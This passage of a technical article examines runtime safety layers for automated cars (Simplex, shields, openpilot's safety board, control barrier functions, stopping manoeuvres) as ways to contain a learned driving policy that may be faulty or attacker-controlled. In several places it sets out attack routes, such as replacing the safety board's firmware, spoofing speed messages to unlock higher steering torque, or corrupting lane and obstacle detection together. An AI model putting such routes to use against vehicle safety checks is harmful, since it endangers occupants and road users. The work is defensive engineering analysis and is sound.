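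That last condition is also the drawback of Simplex. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the complex controller can act freely only within the region that engineers have certified for the backup. If that region is small, the car often hands over to the backup unnecessarily. They enlarge the region by preparing several backups and choosing among them as conditions change, and their system stayed safe when they injected faults. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for protecting learned systems at runtime.

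### Shielding and its model of the world

A Simplex monitor hands control to a second controller for a while, whereas a shield corrects one action at a time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of shield. A post-shield sits between the policy and the environment and replaces unsafe actions, while a pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions from which to choose. Only the post-shield can block an attacker who has compromised the policy, because a compromised policy can ignore the pre-shield's list.

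Engineers compute the shield from a model of the possible states of the world and the results of each action. They first mark the states to avoid, such as collisions. Then they mark any state from which the surroundings could force the car into a marked state, whatever the car does, and repeat this step until they find no more such states. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to another unmarked state, and the shield permits only such actions.

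This method treats the surroundings as an opponent, which suits an attack but makes for cautious driving, since a very unlikely event counts as much as a likely one. A probabilistic shield is less strict and permits an action if the car could afterwards still keep the risk of harm below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues show the weakness of this rule with a four-step example in which the threshold is 10 percent and one available action carries a 10 percent risk. The shield allows the risky action in the first step because the policy could be careful from then on. If no harm occurs, it allows the action again in each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes the risk every time has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, probability of harm. A well-trained policy would seldom do this, but an attacker who controls the policy would do it deliberately.

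Either type of shield guarantees safety only in the model. It can keep the car out of every state that the model labels a collision, but it can't ensure that the vision system has classified an object correctly. Similarly, a proof that assumes dry tyres doesn't cover driving on ice. If the model assumes that the wheels follow the shield's command, the guarantee no longer holds once someone changes that command between the shield and the wheels. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as a fixed braking action, in case the car ends up outside the safe states anyway.

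### openpilot's separate board

In comma.ai's openpilot, the trust boundary is the panda, a circuit board between the driving computer and the car. According to *opendbc*, the repository that contains the safety code, a wiring harness splits one of the car's CAN buses so that openpilot can send its own control messages. At startup, the board keeps the buses silent until the software selects a safety mode. A variable named controls_allowed then determines whether control messages may pass. Switching on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it, as does pressing the accelerator in the standard version. The board also caps steering and acceleration while control messages are passing.

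The board's checks don't depend on anything in the driving computer, so comma.ai tells owners in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that they may change the models, the interface or the sensors, as long as they leave the board's code and the driver monitoring alone. comma.ai has made large changes too, such as the driving model introduced in *openpilot 0.11*, which it trained entirely in a learned simulator. The board's checks hold even if nobody verifies that model. comma.ai focuses its testing on the much smaller safety code, where it requires unit tests to cover every line.

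The board is well placed to stop a compromised driving computer. It doesn't stop an attacker who enters elsewhere, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep, and sends messages directly to the steering unit. An attacker could also bypass the board's checks by replacing its firmware. Release versions disable the mode that lets all messages through, but anyone can compile a version that includes it and install it on their own board. A designer who copies this architecture to protect against attackers should make sure that the driving computer can't install new firmware on the board.

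comma.ai's safety model also requires an attentive driver, and the software that checks for attention runs on the driving computer. An attacker who controls that computer can't make the board pass a forbidden command but may be able to silence the warnings to a driver who has stopped watching the road.

This matters because the board responds to trouble by no longer sending commands. In *Safety*, comma.ai calls openpilot a "failsafe passive system", but the safety of doing nothing depends on how soon the driver steers. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that goes straight on from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane at 16 metres per second crosses the line after 1.4 seconds. Drivers with their hands on the wheel can prevent this, but not if they take the 2.5 seconds that Wu and colleagues assume. In a driverless car nobody would steer, so its safety layer needs a backup controller, as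 in Simplex, and not just a switch that blocks messages.

### Letting the two layers share information

A safety layer that takes no input from the policy has less information about the road and tends to brake needlessly. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce this braking without giving up the guarantee. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer finds obstacles in LiDAR data with a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and settings. This detection limit is used to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned layer misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. However, it has no lane information, so it may also stop for something beside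 the car's path.

Synergistic Simplex adds a channel in each direction between the safety layer and the learned layer. The safety layer uses the first to send the learned layer the constraint its plan violated and request a new plan. It checks the new plan too and brakes if that one also fails, so the car carries out only plans that have passed the check or the verified braking action. The learned layer uses the second channel to supply lane boundaries. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

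Bansal and colleagues tested the lane channel in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the policy's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. Each system drove ten times in each experiment.

| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in neighbouring lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
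|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane channel only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the neighbouring lane, no system hit anything, so every emergency stop was unnecessary. The end-to-end policy in CARLA can't accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs there past an obstacle in its own lane, because it changed lanes before reaching the braking zone. They have not yet run both channels together in one car.

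The guarantee requires that the safety layer use an output from the learned layer only if that output and the obstacle detection do not feed into each other. Lane detection qualifies, but a processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could stop both layers from detecting obstacles. Bansal and colleagues also exclude anything computed from the detected obstacles. Under this rule, the car still brakes if only obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails as well, the guarantee no longer holds, but they argue that Perception Simplex offered no guarantee in that case either, since a car with wrong lane information may drift into oncoming traffic.

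Their own formulas show that sharing increases the risk when lane and obstacle faults occur together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe plan, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The risk is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with Synergistic Simplex. For illustrative values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the risk is 20 percent with Perception Simplex, 52 percent with Synergistic Simplex and 84 percent with the policy alone.

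Bansal and colleagues consider the increase in overall risk marginal, which is reasonable for accidental faults if they rarely coincide, but an attacker can make them coincide. In the simulated car, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data. An attacker who altered that network could hide a parked lorry and shift the lane boundary so that the lorry appeared to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

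The experiments did not include such an attack and assumed correct lane detection and working sensors. For accidental faults, six more completed routes out of ten without a collision is a good trade. For a policy that may be compromised, the safety layer should brake for any obstacle on the path predicted from the car's measured speed and steering angle, regardless of the lane information from the learned layer. This would bring back some needless braking, mostly on bends.

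### Commands changed after the safety layer

An attacker on the actuator side of the safety layer can override the driver as well as the automation. Mohan and colleagues describe how University of Washington researchers disabled a car's brakes and braked individual wheels while the driver's inputs had no effect. Protection then has to come from the actuators themselves or from a route the attacker doesn't control.

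Limits inside the steering unit apply to every command, whoever sent it, but they can fail if the unit receives false speed information. Steering units often allow much more torque at parking speeds than on a motorway, and many get the speed from a message on the bus. An attacker who can falsify this message as well as the steering command may get the torque allowed for parking at 100 km/h. The unit should compare the reported speed with a second source and apply the stricter limit if the two disagree.

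Message authentication lets the steering unit reject commands that did not come from the safety layer. Only the safety layer and the steering unit should hold the key, so that an intruder on the policy's computer can't bypass the layer by forging commands. Even a short authentication code gives useful protection. Someone guessing a 24-bit code 100 times a second would succeed about once every two days, and the next genuine command would soon replace the forged one. The messages also need a counter, or the attacker could record a valid command and resend it later. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the steering unit's own computer.

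A separate braking path covers that case. The safety layer can have its own wire to the brake unit, or the car can have an independent emergency brake with its own sensors. The path works only if the steering and brake units don't share a weakness that lets an attacker take over both. Even then, braking does not straighten the wheels. Suppose an attacker holds the front wheels one degree toward the line in a car travelling at 16 metres per second, 0.8 metres from the line. If the brakes respond instantly and slow the car at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 16 metres, about 0.8 metres to the side, right at the line. If they respond half a second late, it ends up 1.9 metres to the side, well into the next lane.

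## Limiting steering and acceleration so that the car can stay in its lane

The simplest safety layer caps each command at a fixed maximum. It takes a few lines of code and doesn't need the lane's position, so it is easy to verify and hard to spoof. But a steering command below the maximum can still take the car out of its lane if it lasts long enough.

### Fixed caps and their origin

openpilot caps acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and braking at 3.5. For steering, comma.ai explains in *Safety* that the strongest permitted command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways. It cites two international standards for its limits, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622.

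ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* (2014), limits steering by capping the sideways acceleration that lane keeping may cause at 3 metres per second squared. It also limits sideways jerk, the rate at which this acceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed, averaged over half a second. ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018), covers speed and following distance but does not limit steering.

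Averaging the jerk limit over half a second lets an attacker move the car a metre sideways about 0.2 seconds sooner than if the limit applied at every instant. If jerk could never exceed 5 metres per second cubed, the sideways acceleration would take 0.6 seconds to reach its cap of 3 metres per second squared, and the car would take 1.1 seconds to move a metre. The averaged limit allows the acceleration to jump immediately to 2.5 metres per second squared, as long as it doesn't increase again for half a second. An attacker who jumps to 2.5 at once, and to 3 half a second later, moves the car a metre in 0.88 seconds, which matches comma.ai's figure.

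*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which sets rules for approving steering systems, applies the same two limits to cars, with a lower acceleration cap of 2.5 metres per second squared for lorries and buses. Drivers must be able to override lane keeping with a force of no more than 50 newtons. When the system changes lanes at the driver's command, it may add at most 1 metre per second squared to the acceleration the bend already requires. GlobalAutoRegs lists later amendments to the regulation, and ISO has a draft replacement for its cruise-control standard, so a designer should check the current texts.

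These caps are meant to give the driver time to react, and none was chosen with an attacker in mind. ISO describes lane keeping assistance as support for a driver who remains responsible, and states that it does not prevent lane departures.

A cap on sideways acceleration also has to be converted into a cap on steering angle, which depends on the car's speed. For small angles, the sideways acceleration is roughly *V*²*δ*/*L*, where *V* is the car's forward speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels in radians and *L* the distance between the axles. With 2.7 metres between the axles, a cap of 3 metres per second squared allows 4.6 degrees at 10 metres per second, 1.8 degrees at 16 and 0.5 degrees at 30. A single angle cap that was safe on a motorway would therefore prevent the car from turning at a junction. The car that Wasif and colleagues simulated can turn its wheels by 20 degrees. Doing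 so at 16 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of about 34 metres per second squared, more than three times what ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

### How much time a cap buys

A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres between each side and the lane line. Moving one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds implies a constant sideways acceleration of 2 × 1/0.9², or about 2.5 metres per second squared. At that rate the car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.9/2.5), or about 0.85 seconds.

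The correction has to start earlier, because the car has built up sideways speed that it must lose before it reaches the line. If the counter-steering is as strong as the attack, losing that speed takes as much distance as gaining it did. The steering must therefore reverse at the halfway point, 0.45 metres from the start. The car reaches that point after 0.60 seconds, moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second.

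This calculation assumes a straight road, no delay and no limit on jerk. It also ignores the car's rotation, which brings the front corner to the line about 0.1 seconds before the 0.85 seconds have passed. Any delay must be subtracted from the 0.60 seconds, so if the wheels respond 0.2 seconds after a command, the correcting command must come by 0.40 seconds.

Limiting the jerk of the correction leaves even less time to start it. With a limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the correction would need one second to swing from 2.5 metres per second squared in one direction to 2.5 in the other, and would have to start after just 0.17 seconds. The safety layer therefore needs to be able to steer more abruptly than the policy it supervises.

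The table repeats the calculation for other caps under the same assumptions. The last column gives the tightest bend the car can follow at 16 metres per second.

| Cap on sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Car reaches the line | Latest equal counter-steering | Sideways movement after 2.5 s | Tightest bend (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.9 m | 850 m |
| 1.0 | 1.3 s | 0.95 s | 3.1 m | 260 m |
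| 2.5 | 0.85 s | 0.60 s | 7.8 m | 100 m |
| 3.0 | 0.77 s | 0.55 s | 9.4 m | 85 m |

If an attacker holds the sideways acceleration at *a*, the car moves ½*at*² sideways in time *t*, so a lower cap on acceleration delays the lane departure but can't prevent it. In the 2.5 seconds that Wu and colleagues allow for an average driver to react, a car under openpilot's cap could cross two lanes. A cap low enough to keep the car in its lane for that long would prevent it from following many ordinary bends.

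A fixed cap therefore works only if someone or something else corrects the course in time. In openpilot, the driver does this. In a driverless car, the safety layer has to make the correction itself, so it needs to know where the lane line is.

### A limit that depends on position

A limit that keeps the car in its lane has to become stricter as the car approaches the line. Let *d* be the distance to the line, *v* the sideways speed towards it, and *a* the sideways acceleration available to push the car back. Stopping the sideways motion takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), by the same formula as for braking on a straight road. If the correction takes effect after a delay *T*, the car covers another *vT* first. The safety layer can keep the car in its lane only while

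*d* ≥ *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A car drifting sideways at 0.8 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and 2.5 metres per second squared of sideways deceleration available, needs 0.29 metres to stop drifting. It moves 0.16 metres during the delay and 0.13 metres while slowing.

The formula assumes that the sideways speed stays constant during the delay. In an attack, commands that have already passed the safety layer may still be turning the wheels. If they accelerate the car towards the line at 2.5 metres per second squared throughout the 0.2-second delay, the car moves 0.21 metres sideways and reaches a sideways speed of 1.3 metres per second. It then needs another 0.34 metres to stop moving sideways. The total is 0.55 metres, almost twice the first figure. A designer should use the larger figure, and *T* should include the time between two checks as well as the steering delay.

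UN Regulation No. 79 already contains a rule of this form for lane changes. The car may not start a lane change if it would force a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane to brake too hard. The minimum distance between the two is (*v*ᵣ − *v*) × 0.4 + (*v*ᵣ − *v*)²/(2 × 3) + *v* × 1, where *v*ᵣ is the approaching vehicle's speed and *v* is now the car's own forward speed. The terms account for a 0.4-second reaction delay, braking at 3 metres per second squared, and a one-second gap remaining afterwards. For a car at 25 metres per second and a vehicle approaching at 35, the minimum is about 46 metres.

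### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have a general method for turning such a limit into a filter on commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function *h* of the system's state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the lane, leaving out the delay for now, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

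while the car is moving towards the line, and *h* = *d* otherwise. It gives the distance that would remain if the safety layer started full counter-steering at once.

The car stays in the safe set if *h* never falls below zero. One way to ensure this, which goes back to work by Nagumo in the 1940s, is to require that *h* not decrease at the boundary. A filter based on that rule alone would leave the policy free until the last moment and then intervene at full strength. The modern condition applies everywhere in the set. In its simplest version, it requires that

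d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero too. If some available command always satisfies this condition, *h* is a control barrier function.

For the lane, the condition becomes an explicit limit on steering. Let *w* be the acceleration towards the line that the policy requests. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* grows at the rate *w*, the rate of change of *h* is −*v* − *vw*/*a*. Solving the condition for *w* gives

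*w* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1).

The next table applies it with *a* = 2.5 metres per second squared and *γ* = 2 per second, and also keeps the fixed cap of 2.5. A negative number means the filter makes the car accelerate away from the line.

| Distance to the line | Speed towards it | *h* | Largest permitted acceleration towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.85 m | 2.5 m/s² (the fixed cap) |
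| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | −1.0 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 m | −2.5 m/s² |

In the last row, the filter requires all the counter-steering the car has available. If the car starts inside the safe set, the filter never requires more than that, so the car can always obey the limit.

If the designer used the distance *d* alone as *h*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which contains no steering command for the filter to correct. Ames and colleagues describe an extension for such cases that also uses higher derivatives. They also describe a general way to build a barrier function when the actuators are limited, which is to choose a backup manoeuvre and use the smallest distance to danger during it as *h*. With full counter-steering as the backup, this method gives the function used here.

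The filter should change the policy's commands as little as possible. In Ames and colleagues' method, it chooses the command closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the condition. It minimises ½‖*u* − *k*‖², where *k* is the policy's command and *u* is the one the filter sends on, so *u* equals *k* whenever *k* is safe. To correct steering alone, the filter lowers *w* to the limit if the policy's value exceeds it. When it has to correct steering and braking together, it solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

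Suppose an attacker keeps requesting the strongest push towards the line. As the car moves sideways, the filter reduces the push and then reverses it, and the car ends up running along the inside of the line until the attack stops. The car stays in its lane, but with no margin for error. The designer can add a margin by measuring *d* to an imaginary line 0.3 metres inside the real one. This leaves the car 0.6 metres to move in and allows for small errors in measuring its position.

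The value of *a* should be lower than the car's true capability, to leave a second reserve. In theory, meeting the condition also brings the car back if a gust of wind or a modelling error has pushed it out of the safe set. But outside the set, the formula requires more counter-acceleration than *a*, and the car can deliver it only if it has that reserve.

The calculation above assumes the filter can set the car's sideways acceleration directly. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) uses a fuller model that includes the car's sideways position and speed, its angle to the road and its rate of turn. The paper treats the road's curvature as a disturbance that may take any value up to a stated maximum, and limits the steering angle to two or three degrees at motorway speed, compared with a mechanical limit of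 about 35 degrees.

The barrier function in this model has no simple formula, so Xu and colleagues compute it. They start with an ordinary steering controller and a small safe set, then alternate between improving the controller for the current set and enlarging the set for the current controller. They keep only the barrier function, since any policy can do the driving.

Steering and speed control also affect each other, so Xu and colleagues link them with a contract. The steering part assumes that the speed stays within a given range and guarantees bounds on sideways motion, while the speed part assumes those bounds and guarantees the speed range. Their proof covers both systems running together, and they tested the design in CarSim, a vehicle simulator widely used in the industry. If an attacker pushes the speed out of the assumed range, the lane guarantee no longer holds, so a safety layer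 that filters only steering can't rely on it.

Commercial software uses computed limits too. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* describes constraints on front-wheel angle and forward acceleration that come from the company's Safety Force Field, and classifies any command that meets them as safe.

### ShieldNN, a steering filter in simulation

*ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter of this kind, built to keep a car away from a stationary obstacle. The filter takes the obstacle's distance and direction and the policy's steering angle, and returns a safe steering angle. It does not change the speed command.

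Their barrier function requires more distance the more directly the car is heading for the obstacle. With the settings they used, the minimum is 4 metres when the car points away from the obstacle, about 4.7 when it is driving past at a right angle, and 7.7 when it points straight at the obstacle. For each direction, the safe steering angles form an interval. A verification program first checks that this interval is never empty for the car in question. A second program then builds a small neural network directly from the calculated limits, without using driving data. The network leaves angles inside the interval unchanged and moves others to roughly its nearest end.

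Ferlez and colleagues tested the filter in the CARLA simulator, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians. They ran each of three driving policies 200 times with the filter and 200 times without it.

| How the policy was trained | Runs that hit a pedestrian, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrians on the road | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| Pedestrians and filter | 44% | 0% |

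The first row is the most relevant to containment. That policy was trained without pedestrians and drove into one almost every time, yet the filter prevented nearly all the collisions without any information about how the policy worked. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.5 percent to differences between their simple model of the car and CARLA's more detailed model. This result is still weaker evidence than a test with an attacker, who could look for situations in which the simple model is wrong.

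Without the filter, a policy that had trained with it hit pedestrians five times as often as one that had trained without it (third row), presumably because it had never needed to learn to avoid them. Such a policy is a poor fallback if the filter fails or an attacker bypasses it.

The filter also made the car hit the kerb more often. After 6,000 training episodes, the policy trained with the filter hit it in 30 percent of runs, compared with 8 percent for the policy trained with pedestrians but no filter. Steering away from an obstacle often means steering towards the edge of the road, which the barrier function did not include. To contain lane departures, the filter has to enforce the lane and obstacle limits together. If no steering angle satisfies both, it has to brake, which ShieldNN can't do.

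### Filtering commands without knowing the position

A barrier function loses its safety guarantee if an attacker falsifies the measurement of the car's position. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, propose a filter that needs no measurements. It sits between the controller and the actuators of an industrial plant and changes the commands so that no sequence of them can drive the plant into a dangerous state. This works even if the attacker has taken over the controller or the network, as long as the false commands still pass through the filter.

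Their method uses the reachable set, which contains every state that the system can get into under any permitted sequence of commands. If this set lies entirely within the safe set, no attack can succeed, and it makes no difference how clever the attacker is. If it extends beyond the safe set, the filter has to shrink it. Escudero and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They describe the plant by linear equations and assume a known maximum size for the commands.
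2. They add a filter with unknown settings and enclose the reachable set of the combined system in an ellipsoid, because the exact set is too hard to compute.
3. They search for settings that place the ellipsoid inside the safe set, while keeping the difference between original and filtered commands below a chosen level.

Such a filter can treat slow and fast changes in the commands differently, so it restricts the controller less than a fixed cap would. But the ellipsoid can be much larger than the set it encloses. In Escudero and colleagues' example, each actuator follows the equation d*x*/d*t* = −150*x* + 100*u*, with *u* no larger than 2. Starting from rest, *x* can't exceed 1.33, well below the safe limit of about 8. The ellipsoid for the unfiltered system nevertheless extends beyond the safe set, so they conclude that attacks are feasible, although by this arithmetic they are not. The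 error is on the safe side, but it makes the filter restrict harmless commands.

The greater obstacle for driving is the assumption that the plant is stable, meaning that it returns to its resting state when the commands stop, as a heated tank does when it cools. A car does not return to its position in the lane on its own. If someone steers briefly to the left and then straightens the wheels, the car keeps moving at an angle to the lane until it leaves it. Under any constant sideways acceleration, its sideways distance from where it started grows without limit, so the reachable set is unbounded.

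A filter that uses no measurements could bound the car's position only by removing every steady or slowly changing steering command. The car could then neither follow a bend nor correct a drift that had already begun. Escudero and colleagues suggest adding securely measured states as future work, but a car would then again need a trustworthy measurement of its position in the lane.

The approach is still useful in a car for quantities that settle by themselves, such as the motion of the steering motor and, in most cars at moderate speeds, the rate of turn. A steering unit without lane information could bound these with an input filter.

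The other use is to make the lane position stable first. A trusted controller in the safety layer steers the car back towards the middle of the lane with an acceleration of *k* times its distance from the middle, plus enough damping to prevent overshoot. The learned policy can add a correction of at most *w*. If the car starts in the middle of a straight lane, the policy can never push it more than *w*/*k* from the middle. With *k* at 1 per second squared and 0.9 metres of room on each side, the policy can have up to 0.9 metres per second squared of authority (the steering or acceleration a component can command). The trusted controller does most of the driving in this design, so the learned policy can contribute less.

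### Acceleration and following distance

Limiting acceleration, like limiting steering, leaves more time to intervene. ISO's cruise-control standard requires a following gap of at least 0.8 seconds and at least one setting between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. If a car and the lorry ahead are both travelling at 16 metres per second, a 1.5-second gap is 24 metres. If an attacker then accelerates the car at openpilot's limit of 2 metres per second squared, it hits the lorry after 4.9 seconds. Braking at 3.5 metres per second squared can prevent the collision only if it begins within 3.9 seconds. With a 0.8-second gap, the car hits the lorry after 3.6 seconds, and braking must begin within 2.9 seconds to prevent it.

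The position-dependent version is again a barrier function. Ames and colleagues use *h* = *D* − *τv*, where *D* is the gap in metres, *τ* the minimum gap in seconds and *v* the car's speed. They demonstrated it on a small robot that follows another while staying in its lane. The barrier condition limits the car's acceleration to (*γh* + *v*ₗ − *v*)/*τ*, where *v*ₗ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. With *τ* = 1.5 seconds and *γ* = 0.5 per second, a car at 16 metres per second may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared when it is 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at the same speed. At 24 metres, it may not accelerate at all.

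If the lorry slows to 10 metres per second while the gap is 24 metres, the formula requires braking at 4 metres per second squared, which exceeds openpilot's cap. A minimum gap in seconds is therefore not a valid barrier function by itself when braking is limited. Xu and colleagues derive their barrier function from a physical model that includes the braking limits of both vehicles.

A simple version of that calculation shows how much a tight braking cap increases the gap the car needs. Assume that the lorry can brake at 8 metres per second squared and that the car responds after 0.35 seconds. To stop behind the lorry, the car needs a gap of at least *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*a*ₗ), where *a* and *a*ₗ are the braking rates of the car and the lorry. When both travel at 16 metres per second, the car needs 5.6 metres if it can also brake at 8 metres per second squared. If it can brake only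 at 3.5, it needs 26 metres, so even the 1.5-second gap, which is 24 metres at that speed, is too short.

A braking cap that protects the car behind from a false emergency stop can also make the self-driving car hit something ahead. The cap should apply to the policy, while the safety layer should still be able to brake fully for obstacles it detects itself. The ISO standard does not require cruise control to react to stationary objects, such as a parked lorry.

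### How tight the limits should be

Driving around a bend uses up part of any cap on sideways acceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a bend with a radius of 300 metres requires 3 metres per second squared, the most that UN Regulation No. 79 allows. If the bend then tightens, the car cannot stay in its lane at that speed without exceeding the cap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), the United Kingdom proposed letting lane keeping exceed the cap in such cases. A later document superseded the proposal, but it illustrates that a tight limit can itself cause a lane departure.

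On a bend, an attacker can also push the car towards the outside of the lane faster than on a straight road. At 16 metres per second, the car needs a lateral acceleration of 0.85 metres per second squared towards the inside to follow the same bend. With a cap of 3 in either direction, an attacker can accelerate the car outwards at 3.85 relative to the lane, so it reaches the outer line in 0.68 seconds rather than the 0.77 it would take on a straight road. If the safety layer is subject to the same cap, it has only 2.15 left to bring the car back. A designer should calculate the limits relative to the road's curve, with separate values for each side.

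Evasive manoeuvres need a still higher limit on sideways acceleration. At 25 metres per second, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 39 metres to stop. Moving two metres sideways at 6 metres per second squared takes only 20 metres of road, so a swerve could avoid an obstacle that braking could not. With sideways acceleration capped at 2.5 metres per second squared, the same swerve takes 32 metres. The swerve may also cross the lane line, which a lane barrier would prevent.

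It is better to keep the policy's limits tight and reserve hard steering for the safety layer, because raising the limit for every command would let an attacker steer hard too. The safety layer can extend the safe set into the next lane when its own sensors show that the lane is free. The United Nations regulation similarly has a separate category for emergency steering that acts for a limited time when it detects an imminent collision. However, a safety layer that steers around obstacles has to find a safe path, which makes it larger and harder to verify.

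On a slippery road, the car may not be able to accelerate back towards the middle of the lane as hard as the filter's calculations require. Suppose ice limits sideways acceleration in either direction to 1 metre per second squared, but the filter still calculates with 2.5. An attacker pushes the car from the middle of the lane as hard as the ice allows. The filter starts full counter-steering when the car is 0.26 metres from the line, which would be enough on a dry road. On ice the car needs 0.64 metres to stop moving sideways, so it crosses the line by almost 0.4 metres.

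Braking and steering share the tyres' grip. If the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 8 m/s², braking at 7 m/s² leaves √(8² − 7²), or about 3.9 m/s², for steering. A safety layer that brakes as hard as it can during a steering attack may therefore leave too little grip to keep the car in its lane.

The barrier function's *a* should therefore follow a cautious estimate of the current grip, and the safety layer should lower the speed limit as grip falls. On the icy road, the 300-metre bend uses 0.85 of the available 1 metre per second squared of sideways acceleration at 16 metres per second. Stopping an outward drift of half a metre per second then takes about 0.85 metres, nearly the whole space beside the car. At 10 metres per second, the bend uses only 0.33 metres per second squared, and the car can stop the same drift within 0.19 metres.

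## Recognising corrupted control and choosing the response

A position-dependent limit can keep the car in its lane even if nothing has detected the attack, as long as the measured position is correct and the tyres grip. But the limit doesn't determine what the car should do next, so if the attacker keeps steering towards the lane line, the car runs along the inside of that line for the rest of the trip. The safety layer therefore also needs to recognise corrupted commands and respond in a way that suits the strength of the evidence.

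### Six responses

| Response | What it needs | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the command to a limit | The car's speed, and its lane position if the limit depends on it | A real emergency requires more steering than the limit allows |
| Blend it with a safe command | A safe command and a rule for the mixing ratio | Each command would work alone, but their average does not |
| Switch to a simple controller | Uncorrupted sensors for that controller, and enough room to recover | The switch comes too late, or control returns to the policy too early |
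| Brake | Brakes that obey the safety layer, and space behind the car | The obstacle is false, or braking uses the grip needed for steering |
| Stop in the lane | Steering and lane data until the car stands still | Fast traffic is approaching from behind |
| Hand over to a driver | An alert driver, several seconds, and controls the attacker cannot override | The driver gets control in the middle of a swerve |

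Several of these depend on a backup controller, even if it never drives. For example, the filter in *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) keeps the system within a region where a backup controller could keep it safe, so a poor backup makes the filter more restrictive.

The car has to switch to the backup controller while it is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep it safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that even switching at the edge of this set sometimes overrides a policy that would have stayed safe.

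The car should also switch to the backup while the backup can still steer harder if the deviation grows. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the switch comes before the deviation at which the backup's command would reach the actuator's maximum. Suppose a car's backup steers towards the middle of the lane with 4 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration for every metre of deviation, and the car can deliver at most 2.5 metres per second squared. The backup reaches that maximum 0.63 metres from the middle, so the switch should come before the car drifts that far.

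Returning control is harder after an attack than after ordinary bad driving. Jäger and colleagues return control to the learned controller once the vehicle is well inside a region around its path. This is reasonable after a mistake by the learned controller, but if an intruder caused the deviation, the car's return to the middle of the lane is no evidence that the intruder has gone. An attacker who pushes the car off course for five seconds in every 30 would get control back between pushes.

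*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) covers the two simplest stopping manoeuvres, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Once either has started, the automated system can't return to normal driving by itself. The standard rules out sudden hard braking because the aim is to stop in the safest achievable way rather than the fastest.

Braking gently to a stop from 100 km/h, at 4 metres per second squared, takes 6.9 seconds and 96 metres. If the car goes straight ahead on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it ends up 4.7 metres to the side, more than a lane's width. A car with 0.9 metres of room on each side could make this stop without steering and stay in its lane only if the bend's radius were at least 5 kilometres. The safety layer therefore needs working steering for nearly every stop at motorway speed.

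The standard also distinguishes a stop by the automated driving system from a "failure mitigation strategy", a separate vehicle function that stops the car when that system can no longer control it. If the attacker has taken over the automated driving system, only the separate function can help. The standard doesn't cover how to detect a failure or decide when to start a stop. ISO says this is because the industry hasn't generally agreed on how to classify the causes.

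### Handing over to the driver

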